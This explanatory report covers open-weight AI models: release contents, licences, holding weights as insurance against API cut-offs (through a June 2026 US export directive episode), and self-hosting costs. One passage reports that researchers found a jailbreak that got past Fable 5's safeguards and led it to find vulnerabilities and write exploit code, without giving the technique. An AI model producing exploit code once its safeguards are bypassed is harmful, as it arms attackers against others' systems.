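# Open-weight AI models: what a country or organisation gains and lacks by holding the weights, and the security risks of releasing them

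## What an open-weight model is and what a download contains

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep, run and alter. The best known are large language models, which read and write text and computer code, and many now also take in images and sound. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stays on machines controlled by its developer or the developer's partners, and everyone else sends it requests. The difference matters most to governments and companies that rely on AI but do not train leading models themselves. They can download a working system that someone else paid to build, often in another country. How much they gain is harder to say, because "having a model" can mean having the files, having the machines to run them, being able to change them, or being able to make the next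 model, and a download supplies only the files.

### Weights, training and use

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learned in training. They are used in a fixed plan of calculations called the architecture. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and it does not change the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines a "model" as the architecture, the parameters and the code for running them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, in a download that the software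 developer and blogger Willison put at 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer shows the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The larger version of the latest release of Apertus, a Swiss public model, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. A pretrained model continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. To make it one, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training the same weights further on a far smaller set of examples or tasks chosen to change how the model behaves. Safety training is fine-tuning aimed at getting the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. All of these stages change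 the same weights, so anyone who has the weights can continue training them.

A customer who uses a model over an API (an interface for sending requests to someone else's servers) never receives the weights. The owner of the servers decides which version answers, what it costs, which filters apply and who can use it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was available only as a service when it first appeared on 16 July. Within 48 hours demand had strained the company's computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscribers to protect service for those already paying, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Eleven days after the debut, Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. From then on, anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without a Moonshot account.

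### What a release may contain

Developers use the word "open" for packages of very different content. A release may include:

- the weights themselves;
- a model card, a document that describes the model, its training, its test results and its known limits;
- inference code, which loads the weights and runs them;
- training code, which a developer would need to repeat the training;
- the training data, or a description of it;
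- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages of training;
- a licence, which sets out what the recipient may lawfully do.

A recipient needs the weights and the inference code to run the model. Most of the other items are useful to people who want to study the model or build a similar one. The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) scores such items separately, along with others such as peer-reviewed papers, so it treats openness as a matter of degree.

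"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require developers to publish every document in the training set, since the law forbids republishing some of them. An accompanying article, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires developers to share all the data they legally can.

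Hardly any prominent release meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Kimi K3 is typical. Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including fast routines for the model's attention calculations and tools for running AI agents at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). It did not release the training datasets and described only how it had collected them (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*). A recipient can run and adapt K3 but cannot repeat its training. Willison noted that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and not "open source".

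Apertus 1.5 is close to the opposite case. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released it on 24 July 2026 in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* lists its contents as datasets, training recipes, weights with intermediate checkpoints, source code and logs. On the day of release, however, Swiss AI was still promising the technical report, the training pipelines and the checkpoints for "the coming weeks". Downloaders must also give an email address and accept an acceptable-use policy in addition to the licence. These conditions fit poorly with a freedom to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

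Apertus, the documented model, is also much smaller. Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as the larger version of Apertus. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that after a year and more than four million downloads, weaknesses on key tasks still limited how well Apertus could compete. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus was meant to give organisations something trustworthy to build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models. The canton of Ticino, for example, uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. The main American counterpart, Olmo 3, is also documented and much smaller than Kimi K3. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the non-profit institute Ai2 released it with its full data, code, checkpoints and logs, and it has at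 most 32 billion parameters. For now, a government that wants the strongest open-weight model has to accept one whose training it cannot retrace.

### What the licences allow

Developers attach a licence to the weights as they would to software. The short, permissive MIT licence lets a recipient use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the material, provided the copyright notice stays with it. Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom in more detailed terms. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, lists DeepSeek, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Both licences give a hobbyist, a bank and a defence ministry the same rights. Any of them can fine-tune the model on secret data and keep the result to itself or sell access to it.

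Custom licences add conditions, and Moonshot AI's have become stricter. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, the company added one clause to the MIT licence: a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence, which Moonshot publishes with the weights, keeps that clause and adds a stricter one about "Model as a Service" businesses. These are businesses that give third parties access to a language model, for instance over an API, with meaningful control over the inputs. If a company or any affiliate runs such a business, and the whole group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, the company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Read literally, this means a large cloud company would need Moonshot's agreement before using K3 in a shopping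 app, even if it hosted only other developers' models.

Both clauses exempt internal use, whatever the size of the user. Mistral, the French developer, set stricter terms for its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025. Willison reported that the licence gives companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue no rights to the model, even to versions that others have modified.

| Licence | Ministry, for its own staff | Large firm, for its own staff | Large firm selling access |
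|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed | Allowed | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |
| Devstral 2 | Unclear: the test is company or employer revenue | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The Kimi K3 licence terms become a problem for governments when they serve the model to anyone beyond their own staff. CSCS offers Apertus to Swiss academics over an API and needs nobody's consent, because Apertus is licensed under Apache 2.0. A national computing centre that did the same with Kimi K3 would seem to fit the licence's definition of "Model as a Service". The licence leaves open whether a public budget counts as "revenue" and whether a university is a "third party" to the state that funds it, so a cautious centre would write to Moonshot before offering the service.

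How much the conditions bind in practice is uncertain. Lambert observes that courts have tested few of them and that requirements to display a name have largely never taken hold. In late 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) described Chinese developers moving towards permissive terms, with Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 less restricted than their predecessors. Several of the strongest releases of 2026 returned to more restrictive terms. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 have revenue thresholds, and GLM-5.3, the successor to an MIT-licensed model, requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. The disclaimer of liability has not changed. K3, like MIT-licensed software, comes "as is", so the user bears the loss if it fails.

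### Who gives weights away, and why

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places the strongest as of 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese firms had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. That count excludes models that people run privately, which is the use that matters most here, but nobody can measure it well.

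The K3 licence partly explains why Moonshot gives away a model that was very expensive to train. Moonshot sells access to its own models, and publishing the weights lets rival hosts undercut it. Seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day of the release, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. The licence lets users run K3 for themselves for free, but its revenue clause gives Moonshot a way to claim a share of what companies earn by renting the model out. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the clause's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how other companies earn money by adapting models to a customer's needs or by selling agents built on them.

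Some firms profit from a model without charging for it. Lambert points to the old strategy of making a complement cheap. Companies that rent out computers, such as Alibaba and Amazon, gain when the software that runs on them is free. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese laboratories also see open release as a way to earn standing in the global field, and the success of permissively licensed models put pressure on competitors to follow. Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues also credit Chinese government support with a substantial part in these releases, and see no guarantee that the support will last. The Swiss Apertus team has no sales to protect and wants a public alternative to commercial models.

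### What counts as holding a model

To hold a model independently, a country or organisation needs a complete, readable copy of the weights on storage it controls, along with the architecture and code to load them. It must also be able to copy, run or alter the weights without anyone else having to do anything, such as send a key, renew a token or answer a request.

This test depends only on control over the files, regardless of hardware or legal permission. A state that has Kimi K3 on a disk but no machine large enough to run it still holds the model, though it cannot yet use it. A large company that downloads Devstral 2 against Mistral's terms also holds the model, though unlawfully.

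Suppose a European ministry uses Kimi through Databricks, an American data company. The weights of Kimi K3 are public, but the ministry does not have a copy. It has also accepted stricter terms than it would by downloading them. Databricks describes the Kimi models it offers as proprietary and forbids customers to use them, or their output, to build or train anything that competes with them. The K3 licence contains no such ban. The ministry is still better placed than a customer of a closed model, because it can download the weights. If it then loads them onto rented foreign servers, it should keep a second copy at home, since the owner of the servers controls the first.

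Closed weights installed under contract in a state's own data centre are harder to classify, because a state can house a model without holding it. If the vendor delivers the weights encrypted, and they open only with a key that the vendor renews, the vendor still holds the model. The state's data stay in the building, which may be the main thing it wanted, but it cannot copy or retrain the model. If the vendor delivers readable files that the state's engineers could move to another machine and run, the state does hold the model. The contract may forbid this and may expire, but neither would technically prevent the state from using the files.

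A small model derived from a large one may be a compressed copy or a separate model, depending on how it was made. The Apertus team has published sixteen compact models, Apertus Mini, to demonstrate two methods, quantisation and distillation. Quantisation stores the existing weights with fewer bits each, so a quantised copy is the original model in a coarser form. Distillation trains a separate, usually smaller model on the large model's outputs. The new model has its own weights and imitates the large one only as far as its size and training examples allow. Someone who downloads a distilled model therefore does not hold the large one, even if the two share a name. A ministry that lists the models it holds should record the exact files, because a family name such as Apertus or Kimi covers models of very different strength.

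## Access that nobody can withdraw

A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or obeys an order from its own government. The model runs from files that the ministry controls, so nobody outside can shut it off. A customer with API access doesn't have this protection. In June 2026 the United States used export law to cut off that kind of access, and Anthropic's two most capable models went offline worldwide within hours.

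### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and supplied Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that got past some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbroken model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

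The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The department administers export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. This was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, said Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That included a Canadian on a work visa in California and many of Anthropic's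 own staff.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day and said its other models would stay available. Customers who reached Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms lost it at the same time. In the University of Surrey study *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, whichever platform the customer used. Buying access through two clouds as a precaution therefore did not protect a company from the shutdown, because both clouds relied on the same supplier.

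The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. One of these was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and the letter did not affect access to that model.

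Lawyers also doubted that the department had the power to impose the ban. Rozenshtein notes that no previous government order had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. One of the two provisions that the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, though the ban also covered Canadians and Danes. Using a hosted model may not even involve an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a prompt and gets back an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department itself had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. It might argue that access amounts to a transfer of the technology because customers can use it for distillation, but the Harvard Law Review essay considers that argument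 weak.

These doubts were little help to customers. On 23 June, eleven days after the models became unavailable, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued to have the directive annulled.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The requirement for Fable 5, the model most people had been using, remained until the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter against the Amazon jailbreak.

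### How allies reacted

Politicians in allied countries saw the shutdown as proof of dependence. Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and British researchers studying it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected these and similar statements, many of which called for home-grown models. At the G7 summit the following week, President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). The European Commission said that such measures must "not be discriminatory". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*,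 some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that officials wanted the models offline for everybody, and he rejects the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. On his reading, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, then turned to export control because it was the strongest power they could use immediately. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so the order named foreigners, although Americans lost the models too. His account of the motive is convincing, but it does not make customers any safer. A hospital that loses a model because of a dispute between Washington and a Californian company has still lost it, even if Washington meant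 the hospital no harm. Christakis himself says the dependence is real and extends well beyond Europe.

The episode is weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off does, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had already built the new models into their work stopped mid-task, but few organisations can have come to depend on a product so quickly. Losing a model that a tax office had used for two years would be a much harder test.

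### The insurance argument

The case for holding weights as insurance has four premises:

1. A supplier, or the government it answers to, can revoke API access.
2. Nobody can revoke a held copy.
3. The held model is good enough for the tasks that matter.
4. The holder can run it.

If all four premises are true, an organisation that holds the weights can continue its important work through a cut-off. The third depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and what the organisation needs them for. The fourth depends on hardware and staff. The events of June are directly relevant to the first.

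Suppliers have strong commercial reasons not to cut customers off, which is an objection to the first premise, but those reasons offer little protection against a government order. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and a country that sells AI to the world damages its own industry if it proves unreliable. Macron made this point at the G7, warning that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could be switched off like a light. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the incentive exists but argue that a government order overrides it. Anthropic disagreed with the directive and apologised to its customers, but it complied within hours.

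The objection is stronger when it concerns how long a cut-off lasts. Rozenshtein observed in the first days that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The controls ended in under three weeks. Commercial pressure may therefore make long shutdowns of popular models unlikely, at least among allies and in peacetime. It would offer less protection in a serious dispute between two governments, when the supplier's government might accept lost revenue to put pressure on the other.

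Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse powers they have once tried. They concede that they are generalising from one case, and June could have been an isolated accident, but later events support them. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice previously left to the developers. A White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security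 Institute tests*, 2026). The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch.

These later steps delayed or narrowed access to new models but did not take any model away from people already using it. Governments may come to prefer this quieter kind of control. A supplier state can also restore access selectively, as Commerce did on 26 June. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it could then ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China.

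### Why a promise may not be enough

Allied governments could try to negotiate guaranteed access instead of relying on downloaded models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they seek published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron announced work on a platform through which democracies would cooperate on the most advanced models. Such guarantees would have helped in June, when Commerce acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

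The history of satellite navigation suggests why a country might want access that nobody can withdraw. For years the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal that civilians received. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe funded its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make both allies and rivals pay for duplicates.

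Any such assurance is weak because the state that gives it also decides when an emergency justifies breaking it. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse with AI, because private firms own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. They also consider the leading developers financially fragile, because these firms borrow far more than they earn, and a treaty between two states would not stop a developer from going out of business.

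The comparison with Galileo supports holding weights only up to a point. Europe can repair Galileo, replace its satellites and improve the signal, but a country that has downloaded Kimi K3 cannot build a successor from the download. Holding weights therefore insures a country against much less than Galileo does, though the download is free and Galileo required a space programme.

### What others can still take from a holder

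The second premise, that nobody can revoke a held copy, is true of the files. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that developers lose control once they have published the weights. Governments face a similar difficulty, because an order to a supplier stops every customer at once, while an order against held copies has to reach each holder separately, and each holder has to obey it. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers and programmers spread it anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

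A government can outlaw the use of an open-weight model, as it can any other software, but it cannot make existing copies stop working. The think tank CEPA argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI, which is wrong if taken literally.

Suppose a European bank and a European defence ministry both downloaded the same Chinese model last year. They could later lose the licence, the legal right to use the model, or access to the download site, and each loss would have different consequences.

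If the website removes the model, downloaded copies still work. But engineers often write software that fetches a model from its public page whenever a new server starts. If the bank's engineers did this, the bank still depends on the website, and its service will fail when the next server starts after the removal.

A change of licence is usually less serious. A developer can put stricter terms on its next version, as several did in 2026, but this does not normally affect rights already granted for the old one. The copyright grant in the Apache 2.0 licence is expressly irrevocable. The MIT licence has no term on revocation, and a custom licence may contain conditions that the holder must keep meeting. The bank should store the licence text with the weights and record when it obtained both, because the developer may later replace the licence page. If the bank lost a licence dispute, its use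 of the model could become unlawful, but the files would still run.

The two holders differ most in how a legal ban would affect them. The US government has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. If it banned their use and the bank had a branch in New York, the bank would probably stop using the model there at once, and perhaps everywhere, to avoid penalties. The bank could therefore lose the use of the model in exactly the kind of political dispute its copy was meant to protect against. The ministry could carry on, unless it depended on an American contractor to maintain its servers. A held copy protects a state better than a multinational company because a state makes the rules that apply to it at home.

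Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to plan for the possibility that a policy change will make a particular open model unavailable. They recommend storing lawfully obtained weights locally and maintaining the capacity to run them, rather than relying on a hosted service or a download site. Organisations should also have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, and regularly practise switching security-critical work to the open-weight model, because an untested fallback may not work when it is needed.

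Storing model weights is cheap. Even Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard disk, so a government can afford to keep several models it has no plans to use. It should also store the code for loading them and a checksum for each file, a short value calculated from the file's contents that can be used to detect any later change. It should download everything before a dispute begins, while doing so is still lawful and the site still works.

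### Data, versions and costs

Even if no government ever cuts anyone off, holding the weights also lets the holder keep its data in-house, keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes, and plan its costs. A closed supplier could largely provide these benefits by contract, unlike protection from a cut-off.

Data control matters most to organisations with secrets. A customer of a hosted model sends every question, and any document attached to it, to the supplier's machines. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could detect and study jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. A hospital that runs a held model on its own computers need not send patient records to anyone. A closed supplier can come close to this by promising to delete prompts at once, or by installing its model in the customer's own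 data centre. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced new privacy safeguards for business users in September. But a customer of a hosted service still has to trust the supplier to keep its promise, and the supplier's government may be able to demand the data. An organisation that holds the weights can check its own network connections to see whether data is leaving.

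Version stability matters when an organisation has tested a model for a particular job. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July did not behave quite like the one Anthropic had withdrawn. The new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a programmer could send the same request before and after the shutdown and get answers from different models. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. When an organisation holds the weights, the model changes only if the organisation changes it. A benefits office could approve one set of weights after testing and use it for five years, although the model would be five years old by the end. A supplier could agree to keep a specific version available for a fixed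 period and give notice before retiring it, but it could not promise to keep that version running against a government order.

Cost is the weakest of the three advantages. Suppliers change their prices, but some recent changes have favoured customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. An office that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million back would have paid $20,000 a month for Fable 5.1 and would pay $16,000 for Fable 5.2. If it had bought its own machines to escape the higher bill, the purchase would now look worse.

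Suppliers can also change what a subscription includes. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in several plans for up to half of the weekly usage limit, but only for the first week. After that, subscribers had to use credits. A large customer can avoid such changes by negotiating a fixed price for several years. A holder of the weights pays for computers, electricity and staff. It can forecast most of that bill, but has to pay much of it even in months when hardly anyone uses the model.

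## What it takes to run a held model

Running a model requires loading its weights into fast memory, powering the machines and maintaining the software. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds the weights controls the capability on its own terms. This is true only if the government can also pay for inference, which Grogan describes as the main continuing cost of AI. That cost depends first on the size of the model.

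### Memory for the weights

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Each accelerator has its own fast memory. The weights have to fit in it, because the chip reads them again and again as it produces tokens, and an ordinary disk could not deliver them quickly enough. The memory they take up is simple to work out:

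memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Engineers call the number of bits per parameter the model's precision. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so a holder does not have to compress it further to reach that precision. Its 2.8 trillion parameters need 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least ten H200s.

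| Model | Precision | Memory by the formula | Minimum hardware for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 4 bits | 1,400 GB | Ten H200s |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 4 bits | 800 GB | Six H200s |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 16 bits | 60 GB | One H200 |
| The same model, quantised | 4 bits | 15 GB | One desktop graphics card |

Real files are somewhat larger, because developers keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, lists K3's attention layers and image-reading component among these parts in its *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The extra precision helps explain why the download is 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum from ten H200s to twelve. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so in practice a holder would buy two.

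DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's parameters at 4 bits each and much of the rest at 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks*. The version DeepSeek released in August is slightly bigger, with 1.65 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026). It should still fit in one server of eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory.

At the small end, *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, 30 at 8 bits and 20 at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a desktop card with 32 gigabytes of memory, can comfortably hold the 4-bit version. The 8-bit version also fits, but it leaves only about 2 gigabytes for the computation itself.

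That room matters because a running model needs memory for more than its weights. As it processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. Each conversation needs its own store, and long documents need large ones. In the same benchmark study, Nvidia's small desktop computer, the DGX Spark, had room for 56 simultaneous conversations of 8,704 tokens each with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights and a more compact store, it had room for 161.

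Newer accelerators have enough memory to fit the largest models on fewer machines. Nvidia's B300 has about 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Dell's model catalogue lists such a server as compatible with K3, though Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators. The model can also be compressed. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores K3's experts, which make up most of the model, at 2.5 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s. A ministry would have to test how this compression affects the model's answers before relying on it.

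### Why these models suit large services

K3 and V4-Pro use a design called mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts in each of these layers. The router picks 16, and two more always take part. As a result, only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, under 4 per cent, are active for each token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters.

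The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token requires. A chip performs roughly two operations per active parameter, so K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs about 208 billion operations per token. If it used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters every time, it would need 5.6 trillion. The holder still has to keep all the parameters in memory, because the next token, or another user's, may need different experts.

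This trade-off suits a company with millions of users, because its servers process many people's tokens together and keep most of the experts in use. A ministry with a handful of simultaneous users has to buy just as much memory, even though most of the experts are idle at any moment.

Spreading the experts over many chips also means the chips must exchange a lot of data. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 combinations of server layout, network and software settings. On average, communication between chips took up 89.4 per cent of the time. The fastest combination finished the test task in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55. These are simulations, but the fifteenfold difference suggests that a holder needs skilled network engineers as well as chips.

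### What self-hosting costs

An accelerator costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the machine produces. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, uses this formula:

cost per million output tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

Patil ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator that rented for $6.98 per hour. With one request arriving per second, the chip produced about 255 tokens per second, at $7.60 per million tokens. The cost fell to 37 cents per million at 25 requests per second, and to 31 cents at full load. Many online calculators assume nearly full load, so they make self-hosting look far cheaper than it is for a small organisation.

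To plan a real service, a holder first works out how many accelerators one copy of the model needs, then how many copies it takes to meet demand. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) sets out this calculation: total parameters fix the first number, and users fix the second. Suppose that a ministry and a hospital network each want to run Kimi K3 for their own staff, on these assumptions:

- An average request contains 2,000 tokens and produces 1,000, including the reasoning that K3 always writes before it answers. At Moonshot's API prices of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, a request costs 2.1 cents.
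- Each organisation buys two servers with eight B300s, so that one can fail without stopping the service. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, put the cost of one such system at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $203,000 a year.
- Each server produces 2,000 tokens per second at full load, or two answers. This is a rough guess. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) gives 800 for the smaller Kimi K2 on sixteen older accelerators.
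- Four engineers, at $150,000 each, keep the service running and handle the filters and monitoring that an API supplier would otherwise provide.

| | Ministry | Hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000, on 220 working days | 20,000, every day of the year |
| Use | 10 requests each, in office hours | 10 requests each, day and night |
| Requests per year | 22 million | 73 million |
| API bill | $462,000 | $1,533,000 |
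| Own servers and engineers | $1,005,000 | $1,005,000 |

On these figures, self-hosting is cheaper than the API above about 48 million requests a year, or 131,000 a day. The hospital network passes that level and saves about a third. The ministry would pay more than twice the API price. Heavier daytime use would not make self-hosting cheaper for the ministry, because two servers running at full capacity in office hours could answer only about 25 million requests a year. To break even, it would have to find useful work for them at night, such as summarising archives, or share them with someone else.

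The ministry pays an extra $543,000 a year to protect itself from a cut-off and keep its data in-house. Whether that is expensive depends on what the ministry would lose without the model. It could also keep using an API for most work and build a system just large enough for the few tasks that cannot stop, although a reserve server costs nearly as much when idle as when in use.

The threshold changes greatly with the assumptions. If the holder followed Moonshot's advice and bought 64 accelerators, it would rise to 106 million requests, though a cluster that size could also serve many more people. Moonshot charges only 30 cents per million tokens for input it has recently processed, so if nine-tenths of the input were repeated text, the threshold would rise from 48 million to 62 million. The price of electricity matters much less. A B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, which costs about $15,000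 a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 7 per cent of the server's total cost. A European holder paying twice that rate would still spend far more on chips and engineers than on electricity.

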